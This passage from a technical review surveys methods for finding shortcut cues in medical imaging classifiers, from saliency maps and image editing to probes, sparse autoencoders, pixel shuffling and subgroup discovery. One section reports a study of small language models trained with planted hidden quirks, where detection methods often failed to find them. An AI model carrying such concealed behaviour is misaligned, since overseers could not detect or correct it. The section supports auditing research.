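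Some of these changes were probably correct. If an edited X-ray shows an enlarged heart, the score for an enlarged heart should rise, whatever the researchers had asked for. Percentiles can also make a small change look large. Most X-rays show no hernia, so most hernia scores are likely to lie close together near zero, and a slight rise can lift an image past many others. The edited X-rays were also compared with untouched originals, so the measured changes include the effect of any trace the editor leaves. DeGrave and colleagues had controlled for this kind of effect by pasting in random patches. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the edited images may contain subtle changes that human readers can't see. The most convincing results are therefore changes in the scores for findings medically unrelated to the edit, such as a hernia score that rises after the editor adds a mass.

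The experiment did draw attention to a kind of cue that audits had mostly overlooked, the presence of another disease. Earlier audits had concentrated on markers, devices, scanners and patients' characteristics. But the researchers had thought of this cue before they ran the test, which covered only the six diseases on their list. The test could not have revealed that a model relied on a laterality marker, because the researchers did not use the editor to change one.

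Cooke and colleagues write that another editor, RadEdit, keeps the rest of the X-ray intact by editing only a region that a person has outlined, but that outlining regions takes too much work for large collections. Older tools search for the image closest to the original that the classifier labels differently. The classifier's behaviour determines what changes, so a cue that nobody had thought of could appear in the edited image. However, these tools produce lower-resolution images, and their networks are hard to train reliably.

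### Comparing three networks over a whole dataset

A patient's sex affects a whole X-ray in ways that are hard to put into a phrase for an editor. OSCAR, the method in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, tests whether a model relies on such a characteristic by comparing three networks. The test model is the one under audit. The attribute model predicts the suspected cue, such as sex, from the same kind of image. The baseline model predicts the disease, but its training data contain equal numbers of diseased and healthy men and women, so sex is of little use to it. The method has five steps:

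1. Compute a saliency map, by default with Grad-CAM, for each network and each test image.
2. Divide the image into blocks and rank the blocks by their average intensity in the map.
3. Take each block's median rank over all the test images. This gives one ranking of the blocks for each network.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the test model's ranks from the baseline's, and keep the errors, e_test. Do the same for the attribute model to get e_attribute.
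5. Compute the correlation between e_test and e_attribute across the blocks.

This partial correlation is high if the test model differs from the baseline in the same places as the sex predictor does. Using ranks over a thousand images also smooths out much of the noise in individual maps.

Achara and colleagues tested the method on networks they had trained with a strong link between the label and the cue. In the chest X-ray experiment, the label was pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. Of the 5,000 training images with effusion, 4,975 were of women, and of the 5,000 without it, 4,975 were of men. The ranges below cover several ways of dividing the image into blocks.

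| Images | Label and linked cue | Partial correlation, ResNet-50 | Partial correlation, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | Blond hair, gender | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.85 to 0.86 |
| Chest X-rays | Pleural effusion, sex | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Brain scans | Alzheimer's disease, sex | 0.89 | not tested |

The partial correlation also fell, as it should, when the researchers added training images that went against the link. When these made up 40% of the total, it was about zero for the X-rays and negative for the faces.

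Looking for traces of a patient's sex in a network's internal representation would not have shown this difference. With a ResNet-50, a simple classifier could recover sex from the biased X-ray network with an AUC of 0.92 and from the balanced one with 0.91, although the balanced network was much more accurate on its worst group.

OSCAR can confirm that a model relies on a cue nobody can see, but the auditor has to suspect the cue first. To test for reliance on sex, the auditor also has to know the sex of every patient in the data and train two more networks. OSCAR located very little in the X-rays, because the blocks that contributed to the correlation were spread over much of the image. Achara and colleagues suggest that shadows from breast tissue may be partly responsible. When they turned down the regions OSCAR identified, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75% for one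 face classifier but only from 26% to 30% for the corresponding X-ray classifier.

The two networks also had to rely on the same places in the image, which doesn't prove that they use the same features there. In these experiments, low accuracy for one group of patients had exposed the problem before anyone drew a map. OSCAR added evidence that the problem was related to sex, and in the photographs it also showed where the cue was.

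### Sorting explanations without a suspect

SpRAy, the method that grouped the maps of the horse classifier, doesn't need the auditor to name a cue. But it compares maps pixel by pixel, so it groups images well only if the cue is always in about the same place. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, try to overcome this limitation in the detection steps of Reveal2Revise, a procedure for finding a shortcut, removing it and testing the model again.

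One explanation method works backwards from the prediction, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer and finally among the pixels. An auditor can therefore describe an image by how much each neuron contributed, instead of by a map of pixels. Two images with a ruler in different corners get similar descriptions, because the same neurons contributed to both predictions. Software measures the distance between every pair of descriptions and plots the images so that similar ones lie close together. A person then inspects groups that lie apart from the rest. The same calculation can compare neurons instead of images, to find those that the model uses in an unusual way.

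The researchers applied this to a ResNet-50 that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. They had added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some of the melanoma images. Grouping the pixel maps revealed the circle, which is always in the same place, but the images with a ruler were scattered across the plot. Grouping by neurons brought the ruler images together. The comparison of neurons also produced groups that responded to rulers, white hair and a bluish tint.

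Of the newer methods, this one comes closest to finding an unnamed cue, because nobody told the software to look for rulers or hair. But researchers already knew that this collection of photographs contained rulers, skin markers and plasters, so the people who inspected the groups knew what to expect. A new collection from an unfamiliar hospital would be a harder test.

Once an auditor has a few examples of a cue, the software can find more. As in TCAV, a linear classifier gives a vector h that points towards the cue in the network's internal activity a(x), and each image x gets a score:

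score(x) = h · a(x)

A person checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels, and computes the vector again. Pahde and colleagues used this method to find rulers in skin photographs and pacemakers in chest X-rays that the existing labels had missed. The corrected labels would help a developer count how often a cue appears with each diagnosis. The results depended heavily on the choice of layer, however. Vectors from late layers could find pacemakers, but vectors from early layers could not.

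Some planted cues did not stand out. The researchers had added a timestamp to pictures of diseased digestive tracts and a burst of noise to some heart recordings, and they report that such dominant cues may not appear as outliers. The search looks for unusual behaviour, so it can miss a cue that the model uses for most images of a class. Delzer and Bender had found the opposite weakness in SpRAy, which struggled when one group was very small. A related method that describes a model's typical ways of reaching a diagnosis can help with dominant cues.

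The result for brightness is more encouraging, because earlier tests suggested that maps have particular difficulty revealing a change to the whole image. Pahde and colleagues brightened X-rays of enlarged hearts, and this cue was hard to recognise in the plot of neurons but easy to detect when they grouped the pixel maps. Every cue they considered appeared with at least one method, but which method worked depended on the cue. An auditor who doesn't know which cue the model uses would have to run all the methods and then decide which of the odd-looking groups matter.

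### An attention head that responds to corner text

Instead of grouping explanations, researchers can look for the part of a network that processes a cue. Vision transformers make this easier to attempt than older designs do, because they have many small parts that assign visible weights to the image. ViT-Base/16, a common version, divides an X-ray into 196 square patches and processes them in 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads. A head gives every patch a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on a mixture of information from the patches in those proportions.

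Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, searched all 144 attention heads for any that concentrate their weight on very few patches. On an X-ray with lettering in the top left corner, one head in layer 8 gave a single corner patch a weight of 0.346, whereas an even spread would give each patch about 0.005. The highest weight from any other head was 0.124.

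The researchers counted an X-ray as affected if this head's average weight in the top left corner was more than twice its average weight in the centre. By this measure, 123 of 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection and 158 of 200 from the NIH were affected. They then used software to paint over the corner with matching texture. The head's weight on the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and hardly changed in the others, which is good evidence that the head responds to the lettering.

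It is not evidence of a shortcut, because the network in this part of the study was trained only on everyday photographs and could not have learned any connection between lettering and disease. A head that responds to any sharp contrast would behave the same way.

A hospital needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on the head. To test this, Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched the head off in two classifiers that other developers had trained further on chest X-rays, and counted how many of the 200 diagnoses changed. In one classifier, they also switched it off together with two other heads.

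| Classifier | Heads switched off | Diagnoses changed, affected images | Diagnoses changed, other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Stanford images | 1 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Trained on Stanford images | 3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |
| Trained to detect pneumonia | 1 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |

Switching off the head affected images with prominent lettering no more than the others. The researchers conclude that the network stores the same information in many other places, so testing only the predictions misses a real dependence on the lettering. That is possible, because transformers often spread information across several parts, but the results would look the same if the classifiers did not use the lettering.

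The experiment with three heads can't show which of these explanations is right. The two additional heads gave no patch a weight above about 0.09, which is ordinary for this network, and both concentrated on patches close together. The study gives little reason to think that they carried information about the lettering. A more direct test would have been to run the X-rays with the lettering painted out, which the researchers already had, through the classifiers to see whether the diagnoses changed. They report only the change in the head's weights.

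They also trained the network further on 200 X-rays, and the head concentrated on the corner in 62.5% of them, compared with 61.5% before. They interpret this as a sign that training on hospital data preserves or strengthens the shortcut, but with so few images, the network may just have changed very little. The study found a part of the network that nobody had pointed out beforehand, but it gives no evidence that this part affects a diagnosis.

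### Sparse autoencoders and the profession classifier

Networks rarely have one part per concept. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and researchers think that this is because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. Let x be the list of activity values in one layer of the original network for one input. The autoencoder turns x into a longer list z, then tries to rebuild x from it:

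z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here the W's and b's are learned weights, and σ is a function that sets many of the values in z to zero. Training reduces the difference between x and x̂, while a penalty keeps most of z at zero. The autoencoder therefore describes each input with a few active entries, which researchers call features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as "the text is about a woman". Researchers look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly to find out what it responds to. They can switch it off by setting its entry in z to zero, which removes its contribution from the layer.

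Unlike with TCAV, the features come first and people name them afterwards, so an unexpected cue could in principle turn up among them.

Marks and colleagues used such features to remove a gender cue from a classifier that predicts a person's profession from text. In its training data, gender and profession went together, so the classifier could use either. A person judged which of the influential features had nothing to do with the profession, and the researchers switched those off. This required no new training data that separated gender from profession. But the researchers had created the link between gender and profession themselves, so the experiment shows that the method can remove a known cue, not that it can discover an unknown one.

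The method depends on people naming the features correctly, which the data may not make possible. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and must choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form could then stand for "doctor" or for "male". If it stands for "doctor", the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. If it stands for "male", the model may only be expressing a gender that the sentence already states. Nobody could tell from the training data which reading is right, and a hospital would have the same problem if nearly all its patients with collapsed lungs had chest drains.

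Features can also fail on unfamiliar data, such as the data a model meets when it moves to a new hospital. Lee and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues, who used conversations to identify a feature linked to a language model's refusals of requests. The feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. Lee and colleagues draw only on other people's experiments, and their warning about gender and profession is a hypothetical case.

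### A disputed benchmark for removing cues

The profession experiment became the model for a benchmark, called spurious correlation removal, that scores how good an autoencoder is. It has three steps:

1. Train a classifier on data in which two concepts always occur together, for example with only male doctors.
2. Find the autoencoder features most strongly associated with the unwanted concept, and switch off the top 10, 50 or 500.
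3. Measure how much of the classifier's bias disappears.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested whether better autoencoders get higher scores. The true features of a real language model are unknown, so Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial activity built from 16,384 known features. When the benchmark switched off 10 features, better autoencoders tended to score higher (rank correlation 0.65). When it switched off 500, they tended to score lower (−0.64). Even with 10 features, an autoencoder built directly from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

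On a real language model, the scores of two of four autoencoders fell during training, as if training had made them worse. Chanin advises against using the benchmark, along with another one based on the work of Marks and colleagues. This advice concerns scoring autoencoders and doesn't contradict the original result on the profession classifier. But it means an auditor can't use a high score to choose an autoencoder that will separate a cue from the task. The artificial activity may also differ from that of real networks in ways that affect the benchmark.

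Chanin also cites studies that question the autoencoders themselves. Paulo and Belrose found that only about 30% of the features recurred when they retrained the same autoencoder from a different random start. Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than plain logistic regression, including when the test data differed from the training data. Korznikov and colleagues reported that autoencoders with random features did as well as trained ones on several common tests. An auditor who finds a plausible feature therefore has to change the input to confirm that the prediction depends on that feature.

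### Language models with planted behaviours

Researchers often use language models with a planted behaviour, the counterpart of a planted shortcut, to test methods that look inside the network. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the methods' success on such models depends on how the behaviour was planted.

The researchers trained 61 small language models to have one of three harmless quirks. Some models believed false facts about baking cakes, some favoured Italian dishes when the subject was food, and some mentioned submarines in any military context. They used seven training methods. The usual ones give a finished model extra training on examples of the quirk or on documents about it. Their more realistic method added the quirk to the data for a late phase of the model's original training. For each quirk, they adjusted the training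 so that the models displayed it about equally often, because a stronger quirk would be easier to find.

They then tried to identify the quirk by looking inside the models with four methods. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracle's accuracy depended heavily on how the models had been trained. It averaged 41.1% across all the trained models, but only 10.8% for those in which the researchers had built the quirk into the original training phase.

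Quirks that passed from one model to another were also hard to find. When the researchers trained new models on the outputs of the first ones, using a different underlying model each time, the oracle's accuracy averaged 16.3%. Which training method was easiest to detect depended on the quirk, the underlying model and the detection method. Repeating one set of experiments with the training data in a different order changed little, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Sparse autoencoders gave so little usable information that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results.

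The methods worked best when the researchers could compare the altered model with the original. A hospital can't make this comparison because it has no copy of its model without the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues had the same problem with saliency maps.

These results show that a method can succeed with one planted behaviour and fail when the same behaviour is planted differently. Success on planted cues is therefore weak evidence that a method will succeed on a shortcut that arose by itself. The results come from models with about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a preference for Italian food is not a shortcut. They also don't transfer directly to the planted tags and stripes in medical images, because those networks learned the cue together with the task.

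### What remains for a person to decide

With all these methods, a person must still decide whether a feature is spurious. Pahde and colleagues point out that unusual behaviour in a model can be medically valid and simply rare. Their bluish tint, for example, could come from a camera or the lighting, but dermatologists also regard a blue-white veil over a mole as a sign of melanoma. A pacemaker in a chest X-ray is likewise evidence about the patient rather than the hospital, because pacemakers are more common in patients with enlarged hearts. Relying on it becomes a problem if a clinic uses the model to find undiagnosed heart disease.

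Whether a cue is spurious depends on where the model is used as well as on the image, so Pahde and colleagues recommend that developers and medical experts judge the findings together. Automating this judgement still requires someone to first list the spurious cues that the software looks for.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the method may have missed a cue. A low OSCAR score for sex doesn't measure whether the model relies on age or scanner, and an image editor can test only the changes someone requests. Grouping explanations can miss a cue that is very rare or dominates a class. An autoencoder may have no feature for a cue. In Chanin's artificial data, the autoencoders had room for 4,096 features, and Chanin assumes they learned roughly the most frequent quarter of the 16,384 true ones. A hospital tag on 1% of X-rays could be among the features an autoencoder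 doesn't learn.

The language models with quirks give an idea of how often this happens. The researchers had put a quirk in each model and checked that it appeared. But for the models trained on another model's outputs, the activation oracle failed to identify the quirk about five times out of six. An auditor who didn't know about the quirks and relied on the oracle would usually have found nothing wrong.

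## Which tests find a shortcut without explaining the model?

An auditor who groups explanations or names a network's features still has to interpret them. Other tests measure properties of the model without explaining it. Some, like the matched test set that exposed the hip fracture classifier's shortcut, need only the model's predictions and a record of each patient. Others fit a simple classifier to the network's internal features or retrain the network under altered conditions. A hospital that receives a finished model can run some of these tests itself but has to ask the developer for the rest.

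### Encoding a cue and using it

The last layer of an image classifier combines the network's internal features into a score. In the studies of site recognition, researchers trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the scanner or the hospital from such features. If a probe predicts the scanner well, the features contain information about the scanner.

A probe may find information in a model that the model's score doesn't depend on. Suppose one feature tracks the shadow on the lung, another tracks the brand of scanner, and the last layer gives them weights of 3 and 0. A probe can read the brand perfectly from the second feature, but changing the scanner doesn't change the score. If the weights were 3 and 2, the probe would do equally well, but the score would depend on the scanner.

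Tests for encoding can also be wrong about whether a cue is encoded. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 20 shortcut tests in one software package and tried many of them on artificial features. Three gave a positive result every time, even when the features contained no cue. The false positives disappeared when the researchers required seven of 12 tests to agree, but that rule would also miss cues that are present. Across their sample of X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, only five or six of 13 tests flagged the patients' sex, although a probe could predict it almost perfectly from one network's features.

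The probes found sex but missed race. Cajas and colleagues think the networks encode race in a form that a linear probe can't read, because other tests flagged it. But on MIMIC-CXR, three of the five tests that flagged race were ones that always raise an alarm. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recovered race from the features of disease classifiers trained on the same collection, though with different networks and many more images than the 1,491 that Cajas and colleagues had. A probe may find nothing because it had too few patients to learn from.

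### Comparing two sets of weights

*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), published in December, proposes a way to measure use. The last layer has a list of weights for each class, which can be pictured as an arrow that points in the direction in which the score for that class rises fastest. A probe for the scanner has such arrows too. If the two point the same way, the diagnosis and the scanner depend on the same features. A hospital that has the complete model would proceed as follows:

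1. Freeze the network and train a probe on local images to predict the scanner.
2. Check that the probe works. If it does no better than guessing, its weights mean nothing.
3. Express both lists of weights in terms of the main directions in which the features of real images vary. The researchers kept enough directions to cover 99% of the variation, and at least 50.
4. Compute the cosine of the angle between the two lists u and v, which is (u · v) / (|u| |v|). It is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point the same way.
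5. Compare the result with the cosines between unrelated tasks, which in the researchers' data lay close to zero.

The researchers tried this on a classifier that names the body part shown in a fetal ultrasound image. A probe identified the scanner with an AUC of 0.91, but the cosines between body parts and scanners were low. They stayed low when the researchers trained a network to recognise both the scanner and the body part, which raised the AUC for the scanner to 0.997.

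They then discarded images until about 70% of the images of each body part came from a single scanner. The cosines rose in an ordinary classifier trained on the remaining images, and rose much more in one also trained to recognise the scanner. Hospitals will usually receive an ordinary classifier, which showed the weaker signal.

The rise is weaker evidence that the classifiers had adopted the shortcut than the researchers take it to be, because the probe could also have caused it. When most images of the head come from one scanner, a probe can predict the scanner by recognising the head, so its weights can align with the classifier's even if the classifier uses only anatomy. The researchers acknowledge that the cosine doesn't show whether the classifier is using scanner features or the probe is using anatomy. Testing the classifier on heads imaged on a scanner rarely used for them would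 help to settle this, because a classifier that relied on the scanner should do worse on those images.

They also examined SA-SonoNet, a published model that predicts premature birth from ultrasound images of the cervix. Its weights aligned moderately with the weights for cervical length, which doctors use to judge the same risk, and only weakly with those for the scanner. A probe could identify the scanner with an AUC of 0.77, so the model encoded this information but seemed to make little use of it. The model's weights also aligned moderately with those for pixel spacing, the distance that each pixel covers. SA-SonoNet receives pixel spacing as an input, so some dependence is intended, but the spacing also depends on how a hospital acquires its images. A new hospital with different settings would have reason to check how the model's dependence on pixel spacing affects its predictions.

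A low cosine does not rule out the scanner as a shortcut if the model later fails on a new machine, although the researchers say it does. Several features can contain information about the scanner. If the probe relies mostly on one while the diagnosis relies on another, the cosine is low even though the score still depends on the scanner. The method also covers only linear relationships and one named attribute at a time.

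### Varying how strongly a model encodes age

Another way to test whether a model uses what it encodes is to change the encoding. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this with age in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. Because many diseases are more common in older people, they don't treat every use of age as a shortcut. They count an effect of age as a shortcut if it makes the model's errors more uneven across ages without considerably improving its performance.

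Their test trains many versions of the same model:

1. Add a second output that predicts the patient's age from the features used for the diagnosis.
2. During training, multiply the corrections that this output sends back to the shared layers by a chosen factor. A positive factor makes the features carry more information about age, and a negative one removes it.
3. Repeat with 25 factors and five random starts each, which gives 125 models.
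4. For each model, measure how well a probe predicts age from the features, and how unevenly the model's errors fall across ages.
5. Compute the rank correlation between the two. If models that encode age more strongly are also more uneven, the model uses age as a shortcut.

To measure unevenness, the researchers fitted one curve to the detection rate by age among diseased patients and another to the false-alarm rate by age among healthy ones. If s is the average slope of the two curves, the change over a decade is a factor of e^(10s), so an s of 0.02 means about 22%.

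The researchers tested models that detect fluid around the lungs in NIH X-rays. They also trained models on two altered versions of the data, one with a wider age gap between patients with and without fluid, and one with no gap. A negative correlation indicates a shortcut because they measured encoding by the probe's error, which falls as encoding gets stronger.

| Training data | Age gap between patients with and without fluid | Average AUC | Rank correlation |
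|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 |
| Gap widened | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 |
| Gap closed | close to 0 | 0.883 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The test responded as it should, and it found a weak shortcut in the original data, where the age gap was only three years. The experiment also shows that a probe alone reveals little. Brown and colleagues selected models from the two altered datasets whose probes predicted age equally well, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. The average disparity was 1.6% per decade in the models trained with the age gap closed and 47% in those trained with it widened.

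The test can also suggest that a model does not rely on a suspected shortcut. In a model that recognises skin conditions, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the features encoded age strongly, and performance differed by up to 53% per decade. Yet changing the encoding had no significant effect on this disparity. Brown and colleagues suggest other causes, such as acne that looks different in older patients or labels of uneven quality. However, the correlation for acne was −0.177 (p = 0.075), not far from the −0.224 (p = 0.016) that counted as a shortcut for fluid around the lungs. Only the second was statistically significant, and both p-values depend on how many models the researchers trained.

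Yang and colleagues ran a similar analysis on a larger scale, with 3,456 models trained on MIMIC-CXR. For a given disease, the models that encoded age, sex or race more strongly tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.82 in the examples they report. This is compatible with Brown and colleagues' result, because the amount of encoding that is harmful can differ between datasets even if stronger encoding goes with larger gaps among models trained on the same data.

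Yang and colleagues also tested the models on images from other hospitals. A model's AUC in Boston was a good guide to its AUC elsewhere, but its fairness in Boston was not a good guide to its fairness elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic they examined, the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston had only a weak positive correlation with fairness elsewhere. Passing a shortcut test at the training hospital therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will be fair at another. A probe may still help a buyer choose between models, because those that encoded less about patients' characteristics were often the fairest at new sites.

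Shortcut testing requires the training data and more than a hundred rounds of training, so a hospital that receives a finished product can't do it. Brown and colleagues warn that the result can mislead if some groups are small, or if the chosen factors don't change the encoding across its whole range.

### Estimating performance at a new site by shuffling pixels

Brown and colleagues' test needs a named attribute. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, describe one that doesn't, and it predicts how well a model will do elsewhere without outside data. They scramble every image and train a model on the results. Scrambling removes all anatomy but keeps the histogram, which records how many pixels have each brightness. Scanners and their settings affect the histogram, so if the model can still tell sick patients from healthy ones,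 Ong Ly and colleagues attribute its success to the way the hospital collected the data.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model normally and measure its AUC on an internal test.
2. Reset the model and train it again, randomly rearranging the pixels of each image every time it is used. For heart recordings, rearrange the time points, and for text, the words and the letters within them.
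3. Measure the second model's AUC on internal test images that have also been shuffled.
4. Calculate the estimate:

estimated external AUC = normal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5

If the shuffled model only guesses, its AUC is 0.5 and the estimate equals the normal AUC. Ong Ly and colleagues applied this to 11 pairs of training and external datasets, six of which are shown here:

| Data | Normal AUC | Shuffled AUC | Estimated external AUC | Actual external AUC |
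|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston to Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford to Boston | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, interstitial lung disease | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Heart recordings (ECG) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries, readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The estimate was closer to the external AUC than the internal test was in eight of the 11 pairs. On average, the internal AUC was too high by 0.20 and the estimate was too low by 0.04. The estimate's errors went in both directions and partly cancelled, so its average absolute error was slightly larger, at about 0.05, and it was off by 0.18 for the heart recordings. Guessing 0.70 for every pair would have given an average absolute error of about 0.06, although nobody could have known in advance that 0.70 was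 a good guess. The method is therefore clearly better than the internal test, but these 11 pairs don't show that it can predict the result for a particular hospital.

The earlier example of the hospital with markers helps to explain why the estimate tends to be too low. A model that used the shadow and the marker had an internal AUC of about 0.92, and the marker alone would give 0.85. If shuffling destroyed the shadow but preserved the marker's effect on the histogram, the estimate would be 0.92 − 0.85 + 0.5, or 0.57. The model's actual AUC was higher: 0.75 at the hospital that marked everyone and 0.63 at the one that marked patients at random. The formula subtracts the marker's entire gain over chance, although much of that gain overlaps with what the shadow already provides.

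Some of the signal that survives shuffling may also be medically relevant. Ong Ly and colleagues mention obesity, which raises the risk of an enlarged heart and could be visible in the histogram. To check how much of the signal was specific to one hospital, they tested the models trained on shuffled images on shuffled images from the other hospitals. The average AUC was 0.52, so almost none of the signal carried over.

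The estimate can also be too high, so a hospital can't treat it as the worst case. Shuffling preserves a difference in contrast but destroys the position of a patient's shoulders and the style of a laterality marker, so a model that relied on these would pass the test. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that developers who know the task well enough replace shuffling with another alteration, such as hiding the lungs from a pneumonia detector.

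### Searching for patients on whom the model fails

A hospital that has only a model's predictions can look for groups of patients on whom the model does badly. Subgroup discovery methods, also called slice discovery methods, do this without anyone having to name the groups first. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) describes a version for chest X-rays that needs images, correct diagnoses and predictions, and can also use radiologists' reports and scanner records.

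A separate, publicly available network turns each X-ray and any accompanying text into a list of numbers, so that similar cases get similar lists. Software then groups similar cases that share the same kind of error. It compares the words in a failing group's reports with those in the reports of correctly diagnosed patients with the same condition. If "tube" and "line" appear much more often in the failing group, the errors may be linked to tubes and lines.

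To test this, the researchers trained classifiers to detect collapsed lungs on data in which images with tubes or other devices usually showed healthy lungs. They ran the search 100 times on test sets of 300 images. Among the ten images that best represented the group it found, 57% showed a device when the search used only images and 64% when it also used scanner records, compared with 47% of all misclassified images. The improvement was modest, but the distinctive words consistently referred to devices. The search did much better when the problem was a rare view of the chest listed in the scanner records, and worse when the problem was wrong labels in the training data. It also did better when the failing group made up 30% of the test set instead of 20%, so it may work less well for hospitals with few images.

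Some methods that search for unnamed groups need access to the model. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen et al., 2024) lists nine methods, six of which can use or require the classifier's internal features. Searching for unnamed groups can be more useful than comparing men with women because, as Olesen et al. argue, a shortcut such as a chest drain can explain a difference in accuracy between the sexes. A hospital that compared only men and women might conclude that the model was using sex.

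A person still has to look at each group and say what its members have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They gave 15 computer science students groups of everyday photographs in which a model often failed to detect an object such as a train or a giraffe. For each group, the students described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers collected photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

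| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors, not grouped | 35% |
| PlaneSpot (subgroup discovery) | 49% |
| Domino (subgroup discovery) | 73% |

Only Domino, the method that Liu and colleagues built on, was significantly better than showing random errors. Even when a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as for all descriptions of groups found by the two methods. Three students described each group, and all three named the same thing in only a quarter of cases.

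The false leads arise because the software favours images that the model got wrong. It may collect the failed photographs of trains in snow and leave out the successful ones, so a viewer sees snow in every picture and concludes that snow is the problem. A hospital that suspects portable X-rays after such a search should therefore score the model on all its portable X-rays, or preferably on new ones, before it acts. The students were not clinicians and the pictures were not medical, so radiologists might read the groups better, or might be quicker to accept a group that fits what they expect.

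Even a correct description identifies a failure without showing whether a shortcut or simply harder cases caused it.

### The limits of matching and stratifying

Once a hospital suspects a particular shortcut, it can use a matched test set or stratify the results, reporting them separately for each group. Both methods work only on recorded variables. A hospital may know which scanner took an X-ray but have no record of whether the patient already had a drain. Recorded categories can also be too coarse. For MIMIC-CXR, Cajas and colleagues had to put Black, Asian, Hispanic and other patients into one group, which could hide a problem that affects only one of those populations.

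Comparing groups also takes many X-rays. If a model finds 16 of 20 fractures in a group, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. At a hospital where 3% of hip X-rays show a fracture, collecting 20 fractures takes about 670 X-rays. Collecting 20 for each combination of two scanners and two sexes takes about 2,700, and more if the patients are unevenly spread. Each added variable makes the groups smaller, so a small hospital has to choose a few suspected shortcuts to test.

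Matching can also remove information the model should use. If diseased and healthy patients in the test set are matched by age, a model that correctly takes age into account loses that advantage, and the fall in AUC looks the same as one caused by a shortcut. Shortcut testing tries to distinguish these two cases, but only a developer can run it.

Each of these tests varies only part of the context. A test set matched on scanner, for example, doesn't show whether the model works at the stage of care where the hospital will use it. The next hospital can therefore use the result of such a test, or of an external test, only if the people who ran it report what varied and what stayed the same, as in "two scanner makers, one emergency department, all patients imaged before treatment".

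### Which tests a receiving hospital can run

Explanation methods and these tests make different demands:

| Method | Does someone have to suspect the cue? | Access to the model | Data needed | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Usually, to recognise it | Internals, for gradient methods | A few images | Developer, or a hospital with the full model |
| Editing a cue in an image | Yes | Predictions | Images that can be edited | Hospital |
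| Matched or stratified test | Yes, and it must be on record | Predictions | Labelled local cases | Hospital |
| Weight space correlation | Yes, and it must be on record | Features and last layer | Images with the attribute recorded | Developer, or a hospital with the full model |
| Shortcut testing | Yes, and it must be on record | Retraining, over 100 times | Training data with the attribute recorded | Developer |
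| Shuffling | No, but it must affect the histogram | Retraining, once | Training data | Developer |
| Subgroup discovery | No | Predictions, for some versions | Labelled local cases, ideally with reports | Hospital |

Subgroup discovery is the only one of these tests that a buyer can run on a closed product without first suspecting a particular cue. It requires local cases with reliable diagnoses, and it finds nothing if all of those cases contain the cue. Shuffling requires neither local cases nor a suspected cue, but the buyer has to ask the developer for the result. For the heart recordings, the AUC was 0.90 on intact data and 0.88 on shuffled data. Those two figures would have given a hospital good reason to insist on a local test, and the AUC at the second site was 0.70.

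## Can a known dependence be removed, or written down for the next user?

Once developers know that a model relies on a shortcut, they can retrain it to ignore the cue, or they can leave it alone and tell buyers where it works. Retraining requires the model's weights and usually some training data, so a hospital that bought a closed product can't do it. The hospital can act on a written warning, if the developer knew enough to write one.

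### Freezing the network before it sees the skewed data

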